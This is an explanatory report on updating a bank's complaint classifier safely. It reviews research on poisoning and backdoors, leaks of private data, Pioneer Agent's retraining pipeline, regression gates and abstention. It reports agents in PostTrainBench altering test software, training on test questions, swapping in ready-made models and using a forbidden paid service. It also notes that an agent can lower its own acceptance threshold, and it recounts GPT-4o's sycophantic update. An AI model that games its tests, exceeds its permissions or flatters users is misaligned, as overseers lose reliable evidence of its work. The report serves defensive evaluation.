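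A few bad records can compromise a model even when the rest of its training data is good. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, and 250 planted documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on planted examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 harmless ones, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

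*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary users who could only send prompts and rate the answers, not write whole training examples. After training on 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 honest ones, a small model chose a false financial claim in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before. The malicious ratings were about 1% of the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports an earlier result that put the minimum for attacks on human-feedback training at 5%.

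The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the planted content. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 malicious ratings out of 2,000. The bank's classifier picks from a fixed list of 30 types, which is closer to the multiple-choice setting. But its labels come from caseworkers, so customers could influence it this way only if the bank started training on customer ratings.

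The share of planted data does sometimes matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that referred to the target, yet models trained on the rest still came to favor it. Planting 2,000 examples among 5,000 worked as well as planting 4,000 among 10,000. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, including an LLM judge told exactly how it worked. Audits of the finished model sometimes caught it.

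Update agents often have another model write training examples. If that model has a hidden bias, reading the examples may not reveal it. Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting the data, checking where it came from, and auditing the model after training.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples to training data can make planted ones more effective. In their simplest experiment, they put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". A classifier trained on these and on correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 labeled only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7" when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never labeled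 digits without the patch as "7".

They explain this with a simple regression, and a version with made-up numbers shows the idea. Suppose a claims company adds the same footer to 500 complaints about mortgage fees, and all 500 carry the wrong label "payments". The model can blame the subject of the complaint or the footer. Give the subject a signal strength of 3, because many words point to it, and the footer a strength of 1. To fit the labels, the weights must satisfy:

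3 × (subject weight) + 1 × (footer weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights would fit these examples, and training usually favors small ones. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 for the subject and 0.1 for the footer, so the footer alone has little effect. If we add correctly labeled mortgage complaints without the footer, fitting them requires 3 × (subject weight) = 0, so the footer weight must be 1. The model stops misfiling ordinary mortgage complaints, but it now sends anything with that footer to "payments".

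Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the planted ones in task and format. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect. This may help explain why dilution did so little in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, where each planted example came with a matching clean one that lacked the trigger.

The bank therefore can't clear a suspicious batch by training on it alone and finding nothing wrong. Its replay data are clean examples of the same kind, so they could supply the contrast that activates the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues did not test replay data in a routine update, but the bank should still audit the full mixture it plans to train on.

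### Private details

Complaints contain names, account numbers and phone numbers, which an LLM trained on them might reproduce in the text it generates. A conventional classifier cannot reproduce them because it can only output one of 30 types.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) mixed 100 fictional customer records into 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with an adapter. When each record appeared three times, the model gave out the email address, phone number and account number together for 77% of the records, and the email address for 86%. One suppression method cut the 77% to 1%, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 61% to 22%.

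*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that models memorised names and identity numbers to a similar extent whether or not training was limited to a small adapter. The risk varies between models, however. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of private details that could leak from models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, although larger models revealed more to begin with.

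These percentages are better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is in practice. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which also used invented secrets, cautions that such tests do not measure the risk for real private records. Repetition is still a practical concern, because a worried customer may send the same complaint several times.

### How Pioneer Agent builds a dataset

The most detailed published example of an LLM agent doing this work is Pioneer Agent, from the company Fastino Labs. As Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe it, the agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and trains much smaller models. It can build a model from a written description of a task, but its main purpose is to repair a deployed one, and it does that in six steps:

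1. It reads judged records. Each contains the input, the model's answer, a corrected answer, a pass or fail verdict, and the reason for the verdict. The judge can be a scoring rule, an LLM or a person, and a person's verdict overrides the others.
2. It groups the failures by cause and marks each group as fixable by training or external. External causes include badly written prompts and ambiguous inputs.
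3. It probes the live model. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the agent writes new borderline cases to see whether the confusion is systematic. Cases that the model gets wrong can go into the training data.
4. It finds out whether the deployed model is a base model or has had earlier training, and retrieves any earlier dataset.
5. It assembles a new dataset from corrected examples, hard negatives and replay data.
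6. It trains candidates from the base model and tests them, then accepts one, tries again or returns to the previous version.

A hard negative is an example that looks like one type but belongs to another. If the bank's agent adds "I sent money to a scammer", labeled "payments", it might also add "someone used my card without my knowledge", which is still labeled "fraud". Without the second example, the new model might label every complaint about stolen money "payments". Atreja and colleagues aim for 40–60% corrected examples, 25–35% hard negatives and 10–20% replay data, in small sets that typically have 100 to 200 examples for classification.

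The agent also keeps the labels balanced, so that none appears more than three times as often as any other. This stops the model from always predicting the most common type. But if fraud complaints are really 20 times as common as complaints about safe-deposit boxes, a model trained on balanced data may predict the rare type too often when the text is unclear. The bank would need to test for this on complaints in their natural proportions.

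Fine-tuning each version from the base model makes its behavior easier to explain, because that behavior depends on one dataset rather than a chain of earlier updates. Retraining on an old dataset also restores the old behavior. However, the new model keeps nothing from earlier fine-tuning unless the new dataset includes those examples. If the agent replays only 10–20% of the old examples, the new model never sees the rest. In their main benchmark, Atreja and colleagues had the agent train on all the curated data it had accumulated, which avoids much of this problem.

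At the bank, a good diagnosis in step 2 would mark the failures from the faulty caseworker screen as external and those from the scam rule as fixable. The agent would depend on the judge to tell them apart, because in both cases the recorded label disagrees with the classifier. If the judge lacked the new rule, the agent would find no fixable failures.

### A classifier with 30 types

One of the case studies closely resembles the bank's task. A small model sorted 2,999 customer requests from CLINC150, a public dataset, into 30 types and got 84.9% right. The agent grouped the 453 failures and found a few specific confusions. For example, the model had labelled 39 of the 40 misclassified flight-status questions as "time", apparently because both kinds of question often begin with "how long".

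The agent built a dataset of 1,254 examples, and the new model answered 450 of the 453 failures correctly. The agent recognised that one of the remaining three was a mistake in the dataset, which labelled a question about the weather as one about replacement cards. It then added 17 examples to fix the other two, but the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it went back to the earlier version. The run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

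Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 that failed. Corrected versions of those failures were also in the training data, so the 99.3% mostly measures how well the model learned the answers it had been given. The case is good evidence that an LLM can find patterns in failures and spot a bad label, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the trained model is on new requests.

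The other case study involved a model that identified names of people, places and organisations. Most of its mistakes were false positives. The agent added passages without names to the training data, switched to a larger model and raised the confidence threshold for reporting a name. The F1 score rose from 0.345 to 0.810, but better data were only part of the reason.

### AdaptFT-Bench

Atreja and colleagues also built a benchmark, AdaptFT-Bench, to test whether the agent could handle bad records. Its seven scenarios use public tests of maths, science, trivia, programming and summarising. In each scenario, a model starts with clean training data and then receives three batches of about 500 records. The poisoned share is 15% in the first batch, 25% in the second and 40% in the third.

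"Poisoned" here covers any record that would teach the model the wrong thing, whether or not the error is deliberate. One example is a maths problem in which "bought" has become "didn't buy" but the answer is still based on a purchase. The agent should leave such records out. The benchmark also includes records with typing errors, slang or truncated sentences, which the agent should keep because the right answer is still clear.

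The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The baseline is naive retraining, which trains once on every record that arrives. About 30% of the noisy failures get no correction, so the model trains on its own wrong answers. About half of the poisoned records get a wrong correction.

| Stage | Poisoned share of the new batch | Naive retraining | Pioneer Agent | Gap (points) |
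|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean start | 0% | 71.6% | 75.9% | 4.3 |
| After batch 1 | 15% | 62.6% | 77.6% | 15.0 |
| After batch 2 | 25% | 63.3% | 79.1% | 15.8 |
| After batch 3 | 40% | 64.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |

The naive model lost nine points after the first batch and then recovered slightly, even as the poisoned share rose. The agent's model improved at every stage. Across the seven scenarios, the final gap ranged from 16.5 to 43 points.

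### How much of the gap comes from filtering

Much of the gap existed before any poisoned records arrived. The next table shows the gap, calculated from the published scores. The two summarising tasks use ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task and model | Gap at the clean start | Final gap | Change in the naive model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 16.5 | −6.9 |
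| School maths, Llama 3.2-3B | 8.0 | 20.3 | −5.3 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2-3B | 21.3 | 22.6 | +2.9 |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2-3B | 39.5 | 43.0 | −0.9 |
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 14.6 | 17.8 | −1.9 |
| News summaries, Qwen3-8B | 28.0 | 36.6 | −4.4 |
| Dialogue summaries, Qwen3-8B | 13.9 | 24.6 | −4.9 |

In five of the seven scenarios, more than half of the final gap between the agent and naive retraining existed at the start, when both had only clean data. On trivia, the starting gap was 39.5 of the final 43 points. The agent must have gained this early advantage by training better, for example by choosing better settings, not by removing bad records. The paper's abstract reports that naive retraining degrades by 43 points, but the naive model lost less than one point on trivia and improved on science questions.

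The naive method also had no rollback, whereas the agent could make two attempts at each stage and keep the old model if neither helped. On school maths with Qwen3-8B, a naive method with rollback would have stayed at 71.6% and finished 9.6 points behind the agent instead of 16.5. The paper says the agent's score cannot fall, by design. This is only true if the system chooses between versions using the same test scores that the paper reports, which makes those scores a little too favorable.

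It is also unclear how much of the filtering the agent worked out itself. The software that created the noise stored what it had done to each record in a field, and a sample database query in the paper shows the agent grouping failures by that field. If the field was available during the benchmark, the agent could have identified the poisoned records without judging their content, but a bank's records would have no such field.

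In a more controlled experiment, again on school maths, every record had a correct label, including the poisoned ones. The table shows accuracy on 572 test questions.

| Training data | All questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, 40% poisoned | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| All records plus random clean examples | 68.5% | 58.6% | 81.7% |
| Clean examples only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
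| Pioneer Agent's selection | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

Leaving out the poisoned records clearly helped. But the agent's model scored only one point (about six questions) higher than the model trained on clean data alone. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √((0.722 × 0.278 + 0.712 × 0.288) ÷ 572), or about 2.7 points. The error is somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but a one-point difference could easily be luck.

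The agent's model was slightly worse on the noisy questions and improved only on the clean ones. This is evidence against Atreja and colleagues' suggestion that the agent did better because harmless noise had made its model more robust.

The experiment therefore supports removing bad records, but it does not show that an LLM agent chooses better data than a team that trains only on examples it trusts. The agent could still be worth using when a team has no trusted set and would have to read thousands of records to make one. The paper estimates that a complete three-stage run costs $26 to $33, far less than an engineer's time.

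Fastino has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Pioneer as a service that captures a customer's traffic, generates training data from it and deploys improved models. All the noise in the main benchmark was synthetic, and the two case studies ran public test data through the company's own platform. Fastino has released the software that generates the noise but not the agent's full logs, so other researchers could repeat part of the work. The paper reports some failures, including a run in which accuracy dropped to 11% because the evaluation left out a system prompt that the instructions explicitly required.

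### Checks a person can demand

Before training starts, a reviewer at the bank should be able to see where every example came from. A useful entry gives the complaint's number and date, the filing rule in force at the time, and who or what chose the label. An entry showing that a caseworker changed the suggested type is much stronger evidence for the label than one showing that the caseworker accepted it. If a model wrote the example, the entry should name the model and the prompt.

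Pioneer's annotation system can copy a person's correction to other records with similar wording. This saves work, but it also spreads any mistake in the correction. The bank should mark copied labels so that their origin isn't lost, and should not count them as human-checked.

The reviewer should also have people relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If they check 150 examples and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 2%. The sample should include real complaints, examples written by a model, and records that the agent left out. An agent that discards confusing complaints may be discarding those from customers who write in a second language, and a check of the remaining data would not reveal this.

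Checking a random sample of 200 records reveals common mistakes but often misses rare, planted records. If 250 of 100,000 records are planted, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none of them. To find planted records, the bank can search the whole dataset for phrases, footers or senders that occur almost entirely with one label. It can then add a suspicious phrase to ordinary complaints and see whether the candidate model's answers change. Neither check would catch a hidden bias like the one in *Phantom Transfer*, so the bank should also limit which models may write training examples.

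Scanning for secrets is easier to automate. Ordinary software can find most account numbers, email addresses and phone numbers and replace each with a placeholder. The classifier can usually recognise a disputed payment without the number. Names and unusual personal stories are harder to find, so someone should read a sample after the scan. The bank should also remove duplicates, because a model memorises repeated records more easily.

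Finally, the bank should freeze a copy of the full dataset, including replay data and model-written examples. Software can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it with the candidate model. If the bank later discovers a bad batch, it can find every model trained on it, remove the batch and retrain. Pioneer Agent keeps a useful log of its dataset versions and decisions, but it writes that log itself. A separate program should make the frozen copy, and the agent should have no permission to change it. Because the copy may still contain customers' details, the bank must also restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

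## Testing the new model before it replaces the old one

A new model trained on carefully checked data can still do worse than the model it would replace, and a single accuracy figure may not show it. Suppose the bank tests both models on the same 2,000 complaints, and the old model's accuracy is 90% and the new model's is 92%.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,740 | 60 | 1,800 |
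| Old model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 1,840 | 160 | 2,000 |

The new model correctly filed 100 complaints that the old one had misfiled, but misfiled 60 that the old one had filed correctly. The improvement is probably real, because two equally good models would split 160 changed cases this unevenly only about twice in a thousand tests. But the bank would now misfile one in 30 of the complaints it used to file correctly. If 40 of those 60 had a legal deadline, the head of complaints might reasonably prefer the old model.

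Some regressions happen with almost any update. Training the same model again on the same data with a different random seed usually changes a few answers. The bank can do this once and count the changes to estimate how many regressions to expect when only the seed differs.

### From the frozen test set to rollback

Testing usually starts with cheap checks that affect no customers and ends with real use that the bank can still undo.

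The frozen test set is a fixed collection of checked complaints in their natural proportions, and it is never used for training. The overall comparison in the table above uses this set. The regression set contains only cases that the old model got right, so every wrong answer the new model gives on it is a regression.

Both sets need new labels when a filing rule changes. After scam complaints move from "fraud" to "payments", the old model's recorded successes still include scam complaints labeled "fraud". A good candidate would answer "payments" and be marked wrong on every one of them. People therefore have to correct the affected labels before the test, and the update agent should have no part in the correction.

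The next check is on results by group, because a random sample contains few cases of the rare types. A candidate might fail half the cases that the old model got right on a type that makes up 0.3% of complaints, and do no worse on anything else. With 200 random cases, it would pass a limit of two regressions more than 99% of the time. If the bank instead takes about seven cases from each of its 30 types, for roughly the same total, the candidate would pass only 23% of the time, which is still too high for a type where mistakes are serious.

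Safety tests matter most if the model can do more than choose a complaint's type. An LLM that also drafts replies might reveal another customer's details or follow an instruction hidden in a complaint, so the bank should test for both after every update.

In shadow running, the candidate receives live complaints alongside the old model, but caseworkers see only the old model's answers. Labels are scarce, but people need to check only the complaints on which the two models disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 5,000 complaints. If the new model is right on 220 of those, the old one on 130 and neither on 50, accuracy would rise by (220 − 130) ÷ 5,000, or 1.8 percentage points. The checkers should not see either model's answer, because people tend to confirm suggestions, which would favor the old model.

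The bank can then release the candidate to a small share of traffic, which quickly reveals crashes, slow responses and very large errors. Smaller problems take longer to detect. If the candidate handles 5% of 5,000 monthly complaints, a rise in the error rate from 8% to 12% means only ten extra mistakes a month, and the labels needed to identify them arrive weeks later.

Rollback is the last protection, and the bank should rehearse it in advance. The old model may no longer be suitable, since restoring a version from before the new scam rule would bring back the old filing errors. Rollback also does not correct complaints that the new model has already misfiled, so someone has to find them and send them to the right team.

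### What a limit of two regressions can detect

Pioneer Agent, which repairs small deployed models, accepts a candidate model only if it causes at most two regressions. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed count rather than a percentage because even one systematic regression deserves investigation, and a percentage would allow more regressions on a larger test set.

How much such a gate detects depends on the number of test cases, n, and the share of old successes that the candidate breaks, p. If the cases are a random sample, the probability of passing is the chance of zero, one or two regressions:

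P(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

If a candidate model breaks 1% of the cases the old model got right, a test on 200 of those cases will show zero, one or two failures with probabilities of 13.4%, 27.1% and 27.2%. If the test allows up to two failures, the candidate passes about 68% of the time.

| Old successes broken | Chance of passing with 200 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
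|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 68% |
| 1% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 24% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

With 200 cases, the gate reliably stops a candidate only if it breaks several percent of the cases the old model got right. With 1,000, it stops nearly every candidate that breaks 1%, but it also rejects about a third of those that break only 0.2%, which a new random seed alone might cause. Raising the limit to five regressions in 1,000 would pass 98% of these nearly harmless candidates, but also 7% of those that break 1%. The bank should choose the limit and the number of cases together.

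The paper on Pioneer Agent is inconsistent about whether a candidate with exactly two regressions passes. Its main formula allows two, but a later passage rules out any candidate that reaches that limit. Under the stricter reading, a candidate that fails 1% of the cases the old model got right has a 40% chance of passing a test on 200 of them.

In the case study with 30 types of customer request, the old model had answered 2,546 requests correctly. The agent tested the new model on 198 of them and found one regression. The sample was designed to cover every type of request, so it supports only a rough estimate of the total. If it is treated as a random sample, the best estimate is about 13 regressions among all 2,546, but the result is also consistent with as many as 60. The simplest solution would have been to run the new model on all 2,546, which takes very little compute with a small classifier.

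Pioneer Agent also tests each candidate on the evaluation set from the version immediately before it, again allowing at most two regressions. Atreja and colleagues describe this as a ratchet that keeps performance from falling over successive updates, but it only reduces the risk. Two new regressions per update could add up to 20 after ten updates, and a loss on cases from several versions ago might never appear in either test. The bank should keep one permanent regression set and compare every candidate with the best earlier result on it.

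### Repeated attempts at the same gate

An agent can train many candidates cheaply, and each one is another chance for a bad model to pass by luck. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The figure assumes that the ten results are independent. Candidates trained on similar data tend to fail on the same cases, which lowers the figure, but an agent that sees which cases failed can adjust the next candidate to fix them, which raises it. Ten attempts are realistic, since Pioneer Agent needed four to 13 rounds per task when it built models from a written description, and it often trains two or three versions in parallel.

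One solution is to make the gate stricter. To keep the overall chance of accepting a bad model at 5% over ten attempts, each bad candidate should have only about a 0.5% chance of passing, which requires more test cases or a lower limit. Another is to keep a second test set that the agent never sees and use it once, on the final candidate. If a bad model also has a 5% chance of passing this second test, the overall chance falls from 40% to 2%.

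The second test set protects the bank only until it is first used. If a candidate fails and the agent submits another, the bank is again making repeated attempts at the same test. A pass on the first attempt is much stronger evidence of improvement than a pass on the fortieth, so the test program should record every attempt, including failures, and show the count to whoever reviews the update.

### Agents that control their own tests

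Pioneer Agent selects the cases in its own regression set. It must also score 0.96 on the failures it is meant to repair, but it may lower that threshold if it decides that training cannot fix the remaining ones. This can be sensible, for example when a remaining error comes from a wrong label in the dataset. However, an agent that mistakes a fixable failure for an unfixable one can then lower the threshold and approve its own candidate. It would be safer for the agent to send the cases it considers unfixable to a person, who could correct the labels or change the threshold.

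*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that agents sometimes cheat when they train models. It gave LLM agents a small base model, a public test to improve on and ten hours on one H100 processor. The agents could search the web, choose their data and train however they liked, but the rules barred them from training on the test questions, changing the test software or submitting a different model.

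In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent using OpenAI's Codex altered the test software to raise its score, and Claude downloaded a ready-made model instead of training the one it had been given. The researchers then clarified the rules and used an LLM judge to look for violations. They gave any flagged run the untrained model's score.

Violations continued in a later set of agents, where the judge flagged 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one blatant case, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test, repeated them ten times in its training data, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Other cases were harder to spot, such as when Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and changed only the function names. Kimi K2.5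 submitted a ready-made model after its own attempts had produced garbage.

Some cases may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file labeled "train" that contained test questions. The same agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts. The researchers think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard on long jobs like these. A bank could also train a model on test data by mistake if it mislabeled a folder.

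The results show that agents cheat without being prompted to, but they do not establish that cheating increases with ability. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the best agent, Opus 4.6, also broke the rules most often. But the second-best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations and scored almost as well (21.6% to Opus 4.6's 23.2%). The judge may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that had none.

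Agents have since become better at the task. In the original study, developers' instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%, more than twice the best agent's score. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% when it trained one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's instruction-tuned version. As agents approach developers' scores, a high score alone will be less useful for spotting runs in which the agent cheated.

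The judge also flagged agents that studied individual test failures and wrote training examples aimed at them. Pioneer Agent does this by design, because its job is to repair known failures. The problem is that its 0.96 score comes from testing on those same failures. The bank needs to test the repair on new complaints of the same kind to find out whether it works beyond the training examples.

The bank can prevent much of this by keeping the tests on a separate system. The agent submits a candidate model, and a program that the agent cannot change runs the tests and returns the result. The less detail the program returns, the less the agent can tune its next candidate to the test. But an agent that learns only that its candidate failed cannot do much to improve it, so a brief summary of results by complaint type may be a reasonable compromise.

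### A gate that requires an improvement

An update that causes few regressions may still not be worth making. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that also requires clear evidence of improvement. The study covered LLMs that choose from a fixed list of options, as the bank's classifier does. Fixed rules make all the decisions in its system, without an LLM agent.

The gate compares the current model and the candidate on 80 new cases that neither has trained on. It ignores cases that both get right or both get wrong, and counts how many of the rest improved. A sign test then gives the probability of a result at least this good if each changed case were equally likely to improve or get worse. The candidate passes if that probability is below 10% and accuracy on earlier kinds of data has fallen by no more than five percentage points.

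Suppose 11 cases improve and 5 get worse. The net gain is 6 cases, or 7.5 points, but the probability is 10.5%, so the gate rejects the update. With four times as many cases in the same proportions (44 better and 20 worse), the probability would be about 0.2% and the update would pass.

Saeed and colleagues tested the gate on two sizes of Qwen3 model, three times each. The models received four kinds of data in turn: bank customers' questions in 77 categories, familiar data with no change, financial tweets, and general requests, half of which fitted none of the available topics. On the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gate rejected the unnecessary update on familiar data every time and accepted the other three updates, which produced gains of 11 to 33 points on the gate's test cases. Final accuracy averaged 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other methods.

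The gate contributed little of that advantage. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas removing replay data lowered it by 4.8. The gate mainly helped by avoiding a useless update. An earlier version, which allowed an update only if the model had got worse, ended 4.6 points lower. It never updated the model for general requests, where performance had not fallen but could still improve a lot. A bank that considers updates only after performance falls could miss improvements in the same way.

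The gate was too strict for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model. It rejected the update for financial tweets all three times because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm with 80 cases. Methods that updated anyway reached 68.7% to 73.0% on the tweets, compared with 65.9% for SHIFT-JEV. SHIFT-JEV's overall accuracy was 79.9%, which was 0.4 to 1.4 points below the other methods, but none of these overall differences was statistically significant. Updates produce smaller gains on better models, so larger test sets are needed to confirm them.

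The gate's limit on losses, by contrast, looks too loose for the bank. If accuracy on older complaints fell from 90% to 85%, the number of mistakes would rise by half. Each new kind of data also added only 20 cases to this check. If an update broke 5% of the previously correct cases of one kind, a sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of missing them all. The gate also tests two candidates, one half-trained and one fully trained. A useless candidate has up to a 10% chance of passing, so if both were useless, the chance that at least one passed could approach 20%.

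### Letting the model decline to answer

However good the tests, some regressions will reach customers. SHIFT-JEV limits the damage with certified abstention, which means that the model answers only when its estimated risk of error is low enough. At the bank, the other complaints would go to a caseworker. The system sets the cut-off in four steps:

1. It fits a formula that predicts, from signals such as the gap between the two most likely options, whether an answer is wrong.
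2. It lists possible cut-offs, from the strictest to the most permissive.
3. On separate labeled cases, it calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the answers that each cut-off would allow.
4. It stops at the first cut-off whose limit exceeds the target and uses the last one that passed. If none passes, the model declines every case.

If new cases resemble the labeled ones, the true error rate stays within the target with at least 90% probability. The guarantee does not cover new kinds of data, so Saeed and colleagues tested the method on those too. With a target error rate of 10%, one version of the method exceeded the target in five of 27 tests on the smaller model and three of 27 on the larger. A simpler cut-off, based only on the probability of the most likely option, exceeded it in 15 tests on the smaller model and five on the larger.

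That version leaves more of the work to people. On the new kinds of data, it answered only 38% of cases with the smaller model and 56% with the larger. With a target error rate of 5%, the full system declined almost everything, so its perfect record at that level means little. Showing with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes 45 answered cases if none are wrong, and more with each error.

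Abstention also fails when the model is confidently wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, which made every answer wrong, the full system still answered about 60% of the questions. The bank would face this problem if it launched a product that fitted none of its 30 types.

Every update requires a new cut-off, because the old one was set for a different model. Saeed and colleagues set new cut-offs using 160 cases for each kind of data. Afterward, the smaller model's error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, above the 10% target. A new model could therefore pass its accuracy tests and still make the bank's service less reliable if nobody rechecked the cut-off.

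SHIFT-JEV also watches for changes in the model's answers. It uses a chi-squared test to compare the mix of predicted types in the latest 50 cases with the usual mix. Suppose four types are normally equally common, so the bank expects 12.5 of each, but the model predicts 25, 10, 8 and 7. The test squares each difference, divides it by 12.5 and adds up the results, which gives 17.0. The usual threshold for a single test at the 5% level is 7.8, so the mix has clearly changed. SHIFT-JEV sets its own threshold by simulation because it repeats the test as new cases arrive.

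When only the mix of correct types changed, this test detected the shift in 95% of trials on the smaller model and 99% on the larger, after about 36 cases. Detectors based on the model's confidence or the content of the inputs detected it in 0% to 1% of trials. However, the test raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of trials without a shift, above the intended 5%. The shifts it caught may have done little harm, since accuracy mostly stayed close to or above the models' usual average, but the news articles used here were easier than the models' usual tasks.

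The test could be more useful to the bank during shadow running, when both models receive the same complaints. Any difference in the types they predict must then come from the models, not the customers. If the candidate assigns twice as many complaints to "loans" as the old model does, someone should read a sample of those complaints before release.

### Regressions that nobody measured

All these tests can miss a change in something they do not measure. For example, Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty that keeps its general writing behavior close to the original. Both versions chose the correct option about 80% of the time. But when they had to write the answer as text, 85 of 100 replies from the version trained without the penalty ran on after the answer, compared with none from the other.

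OpenAI had a much larger failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. People made the update and decided to release it, so the case isn't evidence about LLM agents, but an agent making that decision would rely on the same tests.

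Before fully releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, had experienced staff try the new model, checked its safety and compared it with the old one in an A/B test on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experienced staff said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

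OpenAI initially explained that several changes had each looked beneficial separately but increased sycophancy in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, so it partly measured how well the update had trained the model to produce answers users liked. Adding more participants would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem.

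The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's general instructions late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

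OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates. The bank should likewise have people read a sample of answers from both models side by side, without a fixed list of faults to look for, and allow their doubts to delay a release even if every score has improved.

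### Safety loss after harmless training

Safety can also decline when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied self-improving LLMs and agents, and called unintended changes for the worse "misevolution". They tested training weights and adding memory in separate experiments, which have different implications for the bank.

In the weight-training experiments, Shao and colleagues compared models before and after training on tasks that an LLM had generated. Most of these models came from Absolute-Zero, in which a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe on the reported tests, which included harmful requests and risky situations for agents. When the researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. They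 note that models became less safe even when the generated data had no explicitly harmful content.

They then tried to repair one model with a short round of safety training, but its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. In a related experiment, a computer-use agent was trained on tasks of increasing difficulty. In the examples the researchers describe, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before the training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites afterward.

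These results are a good reason to run the same safety tests before and after any fine-tuning, even when the data look harmless. They do not show how much safety the bank's LLM would lose after fine-tuning on a few hundred complaints. The Absolute-Zero models started as base models, which generally have little safety training to lose, and their training was very different from learning to sort complaints. However, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters also became less safe. In emergent misalignment, a different effect that Betley and colleagues described in 2025, training on deliberately insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

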